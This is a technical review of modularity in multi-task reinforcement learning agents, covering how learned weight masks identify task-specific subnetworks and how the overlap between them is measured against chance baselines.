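# Modularity in multi-task reinforcement learning networks: separate subnetworks or shared weights

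## Multi-task agents and what modular weights would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to learn from the rewards alone which behaviour earns more reward. Most agents learn one task this way. A multi-task agent learns several with one neural network. Each task could use its own part of the network, or all the tasks could share the same weights, which are the learned numbers on the connections between units.

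The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

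$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t, H is the last step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

The question of modularity applies to both policy networks and Q-networks. A policy network maps what the agent observes to its actions. A Q-network estimates, for each action available in a state, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. For an underwater vehicle with five possible commands, the Q-network outputs five estimates at every step. Robot arms have continuous actions, which can't be compared one by one, so researchers often train both kinds of network together. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for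 such robots, has a policy network as its actor and Q-networks as its critic.

### Several tasks in one formalism

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) adds a set of contexts to the single-task description. Each context c has its own Markov decision process, with the same states and actions as the others but possibly different rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. The agent learns a policy π(a|s,c) or a Q-function Q(s,a,c) and aims for a high return averaged over contexts. The context variable is often one-hot, meaning a list with a 1 in the position of the current task and zeros elsewhere.

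*Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (Laux, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent whose context has seven numbers, three for the water current and four that mark which types of organism to look for. The agent receives a small reward for each newly detected organism of a wanted type, 1,000 for finding all of them and −1,000 for straying too far, and it loses 0.1 for every step. If a red organism is off to the left, the agent should turn toward it under one context but has no reason to under another. The state is the same in both cases, so the context has to change what the network computes.

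### The test environments

MiniGrid is a two-dimensional grid world whose tiles can hold walls, keys, balls or boxes. The agent's view can be limited, and its missions include going to an object of a named colour (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023, *Minigrid & Miniworld*). Laux and colleagues use a version in which the agent collects objects of one colour and must not touch objects of other colours.

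HoloOcean is a simulator for underwater robots, first released in 2022. *A Preview of HoloOcean 2.0* (Romrell, Austin and colleagues, 2025) describes its detailed sonar and vehicle models. The reef agent uses little of that detail. It steers at a fixed distance above the seabed, and a simulated detector reports the number of organisms of each type in four directions.

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot with nine body parts (Farama Foundation, *Half Cheetah*). The agent receives 17 numbers, sets six joint torques and earns reward for moving forward.

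Meta-World is a suite of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. The original paper, *Meta-World* (2019), presents the tasks as diverse but with shared structure. Researchers train and test multi-task agents on a set of ten tasks (MT10) or on all fifty (MT50). In MT10, the network takes 49 inputs (39 observation values and a ten-way one-hot task label) and outputs four numbers (*To Retain or to Adapt?*, 2026). Scores from different papers may not be comparable because the papers may use different reward functions. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that two versions had been in circulation, and that the same method reached 26.2% success on MT10 with the older version and 73.6% with the newer.

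### From one network per task to one network for all

The simplest way to keep tasks apart is to give each its own network. Laux and colleagues built this as a baseline. Their HoloOcean training set has 20 tasks (five settings of the current times four types of organism), so they trained 20 Q-networks and always used the one for the task at hand.

A less drastic design has a shared trunk and separate heads: the early layers process the input for every task, and each task has its own output layer. In the notation of *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026), a paper on supervised learning, the output for input x and task i is

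$$f(x,i)=g_{\theta_i}\big(f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

where θ₀ are the trunk's weights and θ_i those of head i. The model grows with every task added.

In the third design all tasks use one network from input to output, and only the context variable differs. It is worth seeing how little this changes. The first hidden layer computes

$$h=\phi(Ws+Uc+b)$$

where s is the state, c the context, W and U the weights on each, b the biases (one learned constant per unit) and φ a fixed nonlinear function. If c is one-hot, the product Uc is just one column of U. Naming the task therefore adds a fixed vector to the input of the first layer, which raises or lowers the point at which each unit becomes active. The columns that belong to other tasks meet a zero and have no effect.

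Many designs fall between these. *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, multiplies the shared features by task-dependent numbers between 0 and 1. The paper also compares two simpler SAC agents. One is a single network with a one-hot task label, and the other adds separate output layers. On MT10 with fixed goals, the single network succeeded 47% of the time and the version with separate output layers 65%. On MT50, the rates were 26% and 29%. These are averages over three training runs, so the MT50 difference could well be noise.

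Another problem with comparing simple designs to more elaborate ones is that the elaborate ones often have more weights. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) enlarged a simple baseline to match the size of more elaborate designs, and it outperformed them. A better score for an agent with separate parts is therefore weak evidence that the separation caused the improvement.

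The reef agents allow a more direct comparison between the two extremes. In HoloOcean, the single contextual network and the 20 separate networks reached similar returns on the training tasks at about the same speed. In MiniGrid, the separate networks learned somewhat faster, but they collided with wrong objects when asked for colours outside their training. The contextual network mostly avoided these collisions. One network can therefore perform roughly as well as twenty on these tasks, but it is unclear whether it learned one general way of searching or holds several separate solutions.

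### Counting the weights

Percentages of weights are easy to misread without knowing how the weights are distributed across a network's layers. The HoloOcean agent's Q-network is small enough to count. Laux and colleagues give its state as 44 numbers, though the components they list add up to 43, a difference that hardly affects the count. With seven context numbers, two hidden layers of 128 units, five actions and fully connected layers, the count is as follows.

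| Connections | Calculation | Weights | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State inputs to first hidden layer | 44 × 128 | 5,632 | 23.9% |
| Context inputs to first hidden layer | 7 × 128 | 896 | 3.8% |
| First to second hidden layer | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 69.6% |
| Second hidden layer to action values | 128 × 5 | 640 | 2.7% |
| Total | | 23,552 | 100% |

Excluding the 261 biases, one per cent of this network is about 236 weights. Each type of organism has one context input, and the 128 weights leaving it (0.54% of the total) can only have an effect when the agent is looking for that type. The four types together account for 512 such weights, or 2.2%. Nearly 70% of the weights lie between the two hidden layers, where the wiring does not tie any weight to a particular task.

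Other designs give very different shares of task-specific weights before any training. If the network has no context inputs and each of the 20 tasks has its own output layer, 12,800 of the 34,816 weights (37%) are each used by only one task. Twenty separate networks of this shape, also without context inputs, would have about 453,000 weights, all of them task-specific. A measured share of task-specific weights therefore has to be compared with the share the architecture would produce by itself.

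### What the question asks

Suppose that for each task a researcher can find the subnetwork it needs, one that still performs the task when all other weights are set to zero. In practice, the researcher finds it by learning a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Two tasks may need entirely different weights. They may need the same weights, with only the context input making the behaviour differ. Or they may share most of their weights, with a few specific to each task.

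With more than two tasks, we need to distinguish degrees of sharing. A globally shared weight is in the subnetworks of all the tasks studied, a partially shared weight is in at least two but not all, and a task-specific weight is in exactly one. These labels depend on the set of tasks. For example, a weight shared across all four colour-finding tasks might not be in the subnetwork for a fifth task that involves no searching.

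Identical subnetworks are unlikely in a network with a one-hot context. The weights from task A's context input have no effect during task B, so a search for a small subnetwork for B can remove them without affecting performance on B. The question is how large the task-specific parts are and whether they extend beyond the context inputs. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, call it an open question whether contextual agents encode common knowledge across related tasks or acquire it separately for each.

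Separate weights can also perform the same computation. For example, a network could learn the same way of steering around a wall in two separate sets of weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, a study of supervised networks, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) check both whether a network uses different weights for different functions and whether it reuses the same weights when a function recurs, since a network can do the first without the second.

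### Function, structure and the choice of what to count

All of this concerns functional modularity, the degree to which separate parts of a network perform separate functions. Structural modularity is the degree to which units form groups that are densely connected internally and sparsely connected to each other. Researchers can measure it without running the network on any task. For example, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) treats the network as a graph, divides it into 12 groups, and checks whether this cuts less connection strength than dividing copies of the network with shuffled weights.

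Structure is a poor guide to function, at least in the one setting where researchers have controlled it closely. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained small supervised networks that consisted of two 25-unit modules. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit, and a fraction p of the possible connections joined the two. The standard measure of structural modularity for this layout is

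$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules have no connection at all. Even with Q above 0.4, which means that fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between modules existed, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum. These are toy networks on a toy problem, but they are enough to show that visible clusters of units do not guarantee a division of labour.

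The amount of sharing found also depends on whether one counts weights or units. Two tasks can activate the same unit through different incoming weights, so counting units can show heavy sharing where counting weights shows little. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires that only carry information, while the weights perform the computation.

A third option is to look at directions in the joint activity of many units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) did this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, using recurrent networks trained on 11 short cognitive tasks with known correct outputs rather than reward. For a pair of tasks with no computation in common, they tried to disable each task while sparing the other, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation. In networks whose units apply the tanh function, switching off the units most associated with each task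 scored 0.00 on their index of this effect. Rotating the coordinate system so that each coordinate mixed many units, then switching off coordinates instead, scored 0.37. A more flexible linear map raised the score to 0.47. In networks that used the softplus function, single units already scored 0.59. Tasks that share units, or even weights, may therefore still be separable.

### What hangs on the answer

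If a skill has its own weights, an engineer can inspect, delete, or retrain it without affecting the agent's other skills. Béna and Goodman call this "separate modifiability" and list it among the marks of functional modularity. Separate weights also rule out interference, in which training on one task damages performance on another. If skills share weights, an edit meant for one can change all of them, so testing one skill after the edit doesn't show whether the others still work.

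Sharing also reduces the data needed per task, because a shared part of the network is trained on every task that uses it. D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derived conditions under which a common representation helps. Their multi-task versions of three algorithms learned from fewer samples and performed better than the single-task originals. An engineer would probably want a skill to be general in order to transfer it to a new task, but separate from other skills in order to remove it. These aims conflict when the skills have much in common, as finding a crab and finding a shell surely do.

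## Learning a mask to find the weights a task needs

The reef agent's Q-network has 23,552 weights. A mask can keep or remove each one, so there are 2^23,552 possible subnetworks, far too many to try. Researchers instead search with gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks, which changes numbers in small steps that lower an error. A mask entry can only be 0 or 1, so it can't change in small steps, and the method needs a workaround.

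### The procedure

The researcher first trains the network on all tasks as usual and then freezes it, so that the weights keep their values from then on. Each weight w_i gets a new number of its own, the logit l_i, which can take any value. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1,

$$p_i=\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

and the mask entry m_i is 1 if p_i is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A positive logit therefore keeps the weight and a negative one removes it. Training changes only the logits, on data from one task. For the next task, the researcher starts again with new logits on the same frozen weights. Masks for four reef tasks would take 4 × 23,552 = 94,208 logits.

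A small change in a logit usually leaves the mask as it was, so the error has no slope to follow. The straight-through estimator solves this by computing the network's output with the hard mask and the slopes with the smooth sigmoid. In the version that Liu and colleagues use for Q-networks, each weight enters the computation as

$$\tilde w_i=w_i\Big(\big[m_i-\sigma(l_i)\big]_{\text{stop}}+\sigma(l_i)\Big)$$

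where "stop" means that the program treats the bracket as a constant when it calculates slopes. In the output the two sigmoid terms cancel, which leaves w_i m_i. In the slope only the second sigmoid counts, and the derivative with respect to the logit is w_i σ(l_i)(1 − σ(l_i)). Take a weight of 0.8 with a logit of −0.2. Its p_i is 0.45, so the weight is off and contributes nothing to the output. The derivative is still about 0.2, so training can bring the weight back if the task needs it.

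The loss combines two aims, which are to keep the task intact and to keep few weights:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{masked}}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(l_i)$$

The first term measures how far the masked network's action values stray from those of the original network, averaged over states from the task. The second is a soft count of the weights kept, and λ sets how much it matters. The derivative makes the role of λ clearer. If g_i is the slope of the first term with respect to w̃_i, then

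$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i}=\sigma(l_i)\big(1-\sigma(l_i)\big)\big(g_iw_i+\lambda\big)$$

so a logit rises only when −g_i w_i is larger than λ. To a first approximation, −g_i w_i is how much the error would grow without that weight. λ is thus the price of keeping a weight, and a weight stays in the subnetwork if it saves more error than it costs. After training, the researcher sets every weight with p_i of 0.5 or less to zero. The biases stay as they were.

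Training a mask to match the original network's Q-values requires no rewards, but it is a stricter goal than matching the agent's behaviour. The agent uses only the ranking of the actions, so a masked network that added 5 to every Q-value would act exactly like the original despite a squared error of 25. Some weights in the subnetwork may therefore help reproduce the exact values without affecting what the agent does. A very small error can also change the agent's choice when two actions are nearly tied, so the agent's return with the mask applied needs a separate check. If the original agent plays badly, a good mask will reproduce the bad play.

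### Random and deterministic masks

The earlier method of Csordás and colleagues draws the mask at random during training. For each weight, the program draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log\left(\log U_1/\log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right),\qquad b_i=\big[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i\big]_{\text{stop}}+s_i$$

Here τ is a temperature, which they set to 1, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid with the same straight-through trick. s_i exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly σ(l_i), so a weight with σ(l_i) = 0.9 is present in nine draws out of ten.

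| | Csordás and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mask during training | random, with σ(l_i) as the chance of keeping a weight | fixed by the sign of l_i |
| Logits at the start | about 2.2, a 90% chance of keeping each weight | small random numbers, so p_i is near 0.5 |
| What the masked network has to match | the task's correct answers | the original network's Q-values |
| Penalty | α Σ l_i | λ Σ σ(l_i) |

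Both versions restrict the mask to zeros and ones because intermediate values could rescale the weights, and training the mask might then build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

The random version tries each weight in many combinations with others, and Csordás and colleagues use between four and eight draws per batch to make the gradients less noisy. In the deterministic version, about half the weights are off at the start if the random initial logits centre on zero, so training first has to recover a working network. The gradient of the penalty α Σ l_i is constant, so it keeps pushing down the logits of unneeded weights, while the gradient of the penalty λ Σ σ(l_i) fades once a logit is far from zero. Neither paper runs both versions on the same network, so it's unclear how much the measured sharing depends on the choice of version.

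A penalty that is too weak leaves useless weights in every mask, where they look shared, while one that is too strong removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty's strength, α, by training a mask on all tasks together. They raise α until performance starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network reaches, for example, 95% of the original performance. They also found that networks too small for their task share more weights, and that the amount of sharing kept changing as they enlarged networks that could already solve the task. Most of their feedforward networks for arithmetic had layers of 2,000 units. The reef agent's hidden layers have 128 units, so some of its sharing could come from its size.

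Chance seems to have only a limited effect on which weights a mask keeps. In ten image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of ten random pairs of classes. On average, 93% of the weights kept by either mask were kept by both. They also masked only the early layers or only the late ones, to test whether the masked half of the network still worked with the unmasked half. It mostly did, which suggests that the masks had left the original computation in place. The exception was a large network that may have combined several redundant pathways, some of which the mask cut in half.

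### Testing what a mask has found

If the subnetwork, run alone, performs its task about as well as the full network, the weights it kept are sufficient for that task. This doesn't show that the full network needs those weights, because it may contain another set that would work as well.

Running a subnetwork on other tasks tests whether it is specific to its own. In an agent with a one-hot context, however, a poor result can be misleading. The crab mask removes the weights leaving the shell input because they do nothing during crab-finding, so turning on the shell input has no effect on the crab subnetwork. A poor result on shells could therefore come from these 128 missing weights alone, and the other 23,000 or so might serve both tasks equally well. Restoring the shell context weights before the test would distinguish this possibility from specialization in the remaining weights.

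To test whether a task needs the weights its mask kept, a researcher can invert the mask, removing those weights and restoring the ones it removed. If only crab-finding uses the crab weights, the inverted network should fail to find crabs but still find shells. If it fails at both tasks, they probably share weights. If it still finds crabs, the network has a spare copy of that ability. As Csordás and colleagues point out, the test gives a clear result only when the two tasks use entirely separate weights. Liu and colleagues ran their subnetworks alone and on other tasks, but they report no inverted masks and leave removing context weights from the full network to future work.

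A variant of this method works better when tasks share weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for an image classifier on nine of its ten classes, which removed weights used only for the tenth class and kept the shared ones. They did not mask the output layer, so any drop in accuracy had to come from changes to earlier layers. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. The same could be done for an agent by leaving out one task at a time.

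### Specialising and reusing

Csordás and colleagues ask how far a network uses different weights for different functions (specialising) and how far it uses the same weights when a function recurs (reusing). They test both in supervised networks, using arithmetic modulo 100, where only the last two digits of the result count.

To test specialisation, they trained a network to add or multiply two numbers. Both operations used the same input and output units, and a one-hot input indicated which one to perform, much like an agent's context variable. To test reuse, they trained a network to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. They used feedforward networks and LSTMs, recurrent networks that process input over several steps and keep a memory between steps. The table shows the accuracy that remained after they removed the weights in one operation's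 mask, averaged over ten runs, where chance accuracy is 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | first sum | 2% | 100% |
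| LSTM | second sum | 2% | 99% |

The weights for addition and multiplication overlapped only partly, more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which helps explain why removing its weights did so much more damage in the feedforward network. When that network had to multiply with only addition's weights, it tended to add. This fits the point about context inputs, since a mask learned for addition does not need to keep the weights that carry the request to multiply. The LSTM tended to produce answers that were correct for neither operation, which suggests that its two solutions were more entangled.

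The network used almost independent weights for the two sums even though they are the same function, so it had learned addition twice. It seems to have held several more subnetworks for addition, because when Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, the network still got about 90% right on both sums. A mask finds one of these subnetworks, so weights outside the mask may also be able to do the task.

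They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. Addition and multiplication with common inputs and outputs shared more weights than two identical sums with separate inputs and outputs. This is fairly strong evidence, because the identical sums should have shared more if similarity of function mattered more. The suggested reason is that routing is difficult. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring two sets of inputs into the same form, send them through the same hidden weights and deliver the results to different outputs. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, and training seldom finds an arrangement that does both.

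Csordás and colleagues tested this by copying the first sum's input and output weights over those of the second, so that the hidden layers received the same signals for both. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers, which supports the claim. A shared adder was therefore possible, but the original training had not produced one. The result also shows that the method can detect sharing.

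A harder test gave the same result. They trained one network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order, and froze the weights each task used before moving to the next. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each scrambling and reused all the later layers. Yet less than 20% of the weights a task used in those later layers came from earlier tasks, until a layer ran out of free weights. Sharing rose substantially when they initialized the mask with an 88% chance of keeping weights from earlier tasks and a 27% chance of keeping free ones.

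The reef agent's tasks all use the same state inputs and the same five actions, so on this account they would share many weights even if they had little else in common. Liu and colleagues report extensive sharing in their navigation agents, but we would expect that from the wiring, so sharing alone isn't evidence that the tasks have a common way of searching.

### Parts within a single task

Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then trained masks on a subset of the data in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masks removed weights that the network needed for "jump" in combinations, including almost half of the output weights for the jump move. The network had apparently learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule for all of them.

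Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object that this experiment never looked for a subnetwork that performs a general operation such as "repeat". They search for such subnetworks directly, also using supervised learning. Their network picks the odd one out of four images. The other three follow a rule with two conditions, for example that one shape is inside another and touches it. The researchers train the network only on the combined rule, then train one mask on puzzles in which only "inside" matters and another on puzzles in which only "contact" matters.

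Each test puzzle contains three images that meet both conditions and a fourth that breaks one. In some puzzles, the fourth image shows two shapes that touch, but neither is inside the other, so solving the puzzle requires the "inside" condition. In others, one shape is inside the other without touching it, so solving the puzzle requires "contact". A subnetwork for "inside" should solve the first kind and fail at the second, and the network without that subnetwork should do the opposite. If the network has learned the rule as one indivisible pattern, neither should do better on one kind than on the other.

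They trained their masks with a third method, continuous sparsification. It replaces σ(l_i) with σ(βl_i) and raises β to 200 during training, so the values in a soft mask gradually move toward 0 or 1 without random draws. The networks were two image classifiers, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and the language model BERT-Small, whose task was to identify sentences with mismatched singular and plural words.

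The subnetworks passed the first half of the test in all sixteen combinations of network, task and condition, doing better on the condition they were for by a statistically significant margin. Results for the second half were less clear. After the researchers removed the subnetwork, the difference between conditions was significant at the 5% level in eight of the sixteen combinations. In ResNet50, for example, the difference was significant for both "inside" and "number of shapes" when the rule combined those two, but only for contact when the rule combined number and contact.

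As a control, Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks with random weights. They still found subnetworks that computed one condition and not the other. Choosing which weights to drop is evidently a form of training, and it can create an ability that the network didn't have. When they removed these subnetworks, however, the random ResNet50 fell to chance on both conditions, and the random BERT-Small often lost the condition that the removed subnetwork didn't compute. Three of the six ResNet50 results from trained networks were not significantly different from the random ones. A subnetwork that works alone is therefore weak evidence of modularity without the removal test. Anyone who masks a reinforcement learning agent should run the random control as well.

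The selection procedure also favors finding separation. For each trained network and condition, the researchers tried 24 settings of the mask training, discarded masks with less than 90% accuracy on their own condition, and kept the setting with the cleanest separation after removal. They chose the setting on separate validation puzzles, so the selection isn't circular, but the result shows that a separating mask exists and is weaker evidence of how separate the conditions typically are. The random networks used the settings chosen for the trained ones, without their own search, which makes the control somewhat lenient.

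The subnetworks are also not always small. In two of the three ResNet50 networks for number and contact, the contact subnetworks contained between 31% and 42% of the weights their masks covered, while the number subnetworks contained under 3%. These masks covered different layers, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, contact was the condition that separated well, so a subnetwork's size does not reliably indicate its independence. Many of the masks also left the early layers untouched, so both conditions shared those layers.

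The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. "Inside" and "contact" are different functions of the same images, so separate subnetworks for them show specialisation, which Csordás and colleagues also found to a degree. Lepori and colleagues don't test whether a network uses the same weights when a function recurs with other inputs and outputs, so the evidence against reuse stands. However, that evidence comes from supervised networks, and an agent that learns from reward might differ.

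### Masking an agent's memory

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) applied a differentiable mask to DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its environment and has a recurrent memory. The agent needed this memory for a task in MiniGrid. The researchers found subnetworks that kept full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original weights. These subnetworks appeared early in training, and applying them as masks to partly trained agents improved the agents' performance.

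The low figure describes how an agent stores one kind of skill and doesn't measure sharing between tasks. The navigation agents' Q-networks kept a far larger share, most of their weights. That gap could come from the size of the networks, the strength of the penalty or what each masked network had to preserve, so it doesn't establish a difference between memory and navigation. The improvement in unfinished agents is another case of a mask adding something, as in the random networks above. The best evidence that the subnetworks matter in the intact agent is probably that Sobotka and colleagues used them to change its behaviour after training, succeeding 90% of the time on average.

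Masks can also protect an old skill while a network learns a new one. Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu (2023), in *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer*, learned a binary mask over the last layer of an image classifier, froze the weights it kept, and trained the rest on images in another style, such as sketches after photographs. Compared with training the whole layer, this preserved between 0.9 and 8.8 percentage points more accuracy on the old style, depending on which style came first, but the remaining weights learned the new style less well, with accuracy between 1.9 and 8.6 points lower.

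### Why lottery tickets are a different matter

Masks over weights are also central to the lottery ticket hypothesis. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) propose that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights, without needing more training steps.

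To find one, they train the full network, remove the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their original starting values and train again. Repeating this over several rounds gives smaller subnetworks than doing all the removal in one round. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% left, its performance fell back to the full network's. The starting values were essential. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values, accuracy fell below the full network's once 21% of the weights remained. With the original values, this didn't happen until 2.9% remained.

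A mask learned over frozen weights is meant to show which weights a trained network uses for a task, whereas retraining a subnetwork shows which connections can learn it. The two methods can give different results because retraining may build a skill in connections that the multi-task network used for something else. For example, the trained reef agent might use separate weights for finding crabs and finding shells, even if the same small subnetwork could learn to do both.

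## Measuring how far the subnetworks of different tasks overlap

Once each task has its own mask over the same frozen weights, a researcher can compare the masks weight by weight. Csordás and colleagues use two measures for a pair of tasks. Intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index, divides the number of weights in both subnetworks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same number by the size of the smaller subnetwork. If A and B are the two sets of weights,

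$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{IoMin}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

IoU and IoMin are both 0 when the tasks have no weights in common and 1 when the masks are identical, but they can differ widely when one subnetwork is much larger than the other. In the arithmetic network, multiplication's subnetwork was 3.8 times the size of addition's, so the IoU could be at most 1/3.8, or about 0.26. It would reach that maximum if multiplication used all of addition's weights, and IoMin would then be 1.

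For more than two tasks, Liu and colleagues sort the weights into three groups: globally shared, partially shared and task-specific. They first discard the weights that no task uses, so their percentages are fractions of the used weights only.

### A worked example

Take an invented network with 1,000 weights and masks for four tasks, A to D.

| Subnetworks containing the weight | Weights | Label |
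|---|---:|---|
| A, B, C and D | 160 | globally shared |
| A, B and C | 160 | partially shared |
| A and B | 80 | partially shared |
| C and D | 20 | partially shared |
| A only | 100 | task-specific |
| B only | 100 | task-specific |
| C only | 160 | task-specific |
| D only | 20 | task-specific |
| none | 200 | unused |

A, B and C have 500 weights each, and D has 200. Of the 800 used weights, 160 (20%) are globally shared, 260 (32.5%) partially shared and 380 (47.5%) task-specific.

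A and B share 400 of the 600 weights in their union, so their IoU is 0.67 and their IoMin is 0.80. A and D share 160 of 540, so their IoU is only 0.30, but their IoMin is also 0.80 because, in both pairs, four fifths of the smaller subnetwork lies inside the other.

Task D's small subnetwork also limits the global share. A weight outside D can't be globally shared, so the share could not exceed 200 of the 800 used weights (25%), however much A, B and C overlapped. Without task D, 320 of the remaining 780 used weights (41%) would be globally shared. Adding a task can never increase the number of globally shared weights, so studies with different numbers of tasks are not directly comparable.

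### The overlap expected by chance

Two masks overlap to some extent even if they are unrelated. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, worked out how much for a problem in ecology, where the question is whether two species occur in the same places more often than chance predicts. If one mask keeps each weight with probability p₁ and the other independently with probability p₂, the expected value is

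$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IoU}]=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}$$

The numerator is the chance that both masks keep a given weight, and the denominator is the chance that at least one does. If both masks keep the same fraction p of the weights, the ratio simplifies to p/(2−p). For IoMin, the chance value is roughly the larger of the two kept fractions, p₁ and p₂.

The same reasoning extends to n tasks. All n masks keep a weight with probability pⁿ, and at least one keeps it with probability 1−(1−p)ⁿ. The expected shares of used weights are then approximately

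$$\text{globally shared}=\frac{p^n}{1-(1-p)^n},\qquad \text{task-specific}=\frac{np(1-p)^{n-1}}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

If two independent random masks each keep a fraction p = 0.9 of the weights, their expected IoU is 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82. With four such masks, a weight has a 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 chance of being in all four, and almost every weight is in at least one, so about 66% of the used weights are shared by all four tasks. With p = 0.05, the expected IoU of two masks is 0.05/1.95 ≈ 0.03, and the share of used weights that are in all four masks is 0.00000625/0.185, or about 0.003%.

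| Fraction each mask keeps | IoU of two masks | Globally shared by four | Task-specific among four |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 66% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 7% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.003% | 92% |

If four tasks share 66% of their used weights, the overlap is thus about what chance predicts when each mask keeps 90% of the network, but far more than chance predicts when each keeps 5%. A tiny task-specific share is also uninformative when the masks keep nearly everything. This caveat applies to the navigation agents, whose very high shares of common weights come from masks that removed only a minority of the network. The chance baseline also falls as the number of tasks grows. At p = 0.9, the expected global share is 82% for two tasks and 35% for ten.

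In the invented network, A and B each keep half the weights, so their IoU would be 0.33 by chance, but it is 0.67. Across all four masks, we would expect about 25 globally shared, 550 partially shared and 325 task-specific weights by chance, but the actual numbers are 160, 260 and 380. Both globally shared and task-specific weights are more common than expected by chance, as they would be if the tasks had a common core and separate additions. A single average IoU would not show that both counts are higher.

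Chung and colleagues subtract the expected IoU from the observed IoU and provide a significance test for the difference. The size of the difference is more informative than its significance, because even a small difference can be significant in a network. For two masks that each keep half of the reef agent's 23,552 weights, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.0025, so an IoU only 0.01 above chance would pass the test.

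The simple formula also assumes that all weights are equally likely to survive, which is rarely true across layers. Suppose two unrelated masks both keep 90% of one layer and 10% of another layer of the same size. Each keeps half the weights overall, so the formula gives an IoU of 0.33, but the expected value is 0.41/0.59, or 0.69. Researchers can get a better baseline by randomly shuffling each mask's ones and zeros within each layer, recalculating the overlap, and repeating this many times. If some units are inactive in every task, the shuffle should also preserve how many weights each unit keeps.

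### Other sources of error

Shuffled masks correct for how many weights the masks keep and where. Other errors need different controls.

| Source of error | Control |
|---|---|
| The sparsity penalty is too weak, so unneeded weights remain | A sweep over penalty strengths |
| Masks start from the same values | Repeated masks for the same task, with different starting values |
| Scores for choosing weights depend on the same initial weights | Networks trained from different seeds |
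| Several subnetworks can perform one task | Repeated masks and removal tests |
| The set of tasks determines what counts as globally shared | The same calculation on smaller sets of tasks |

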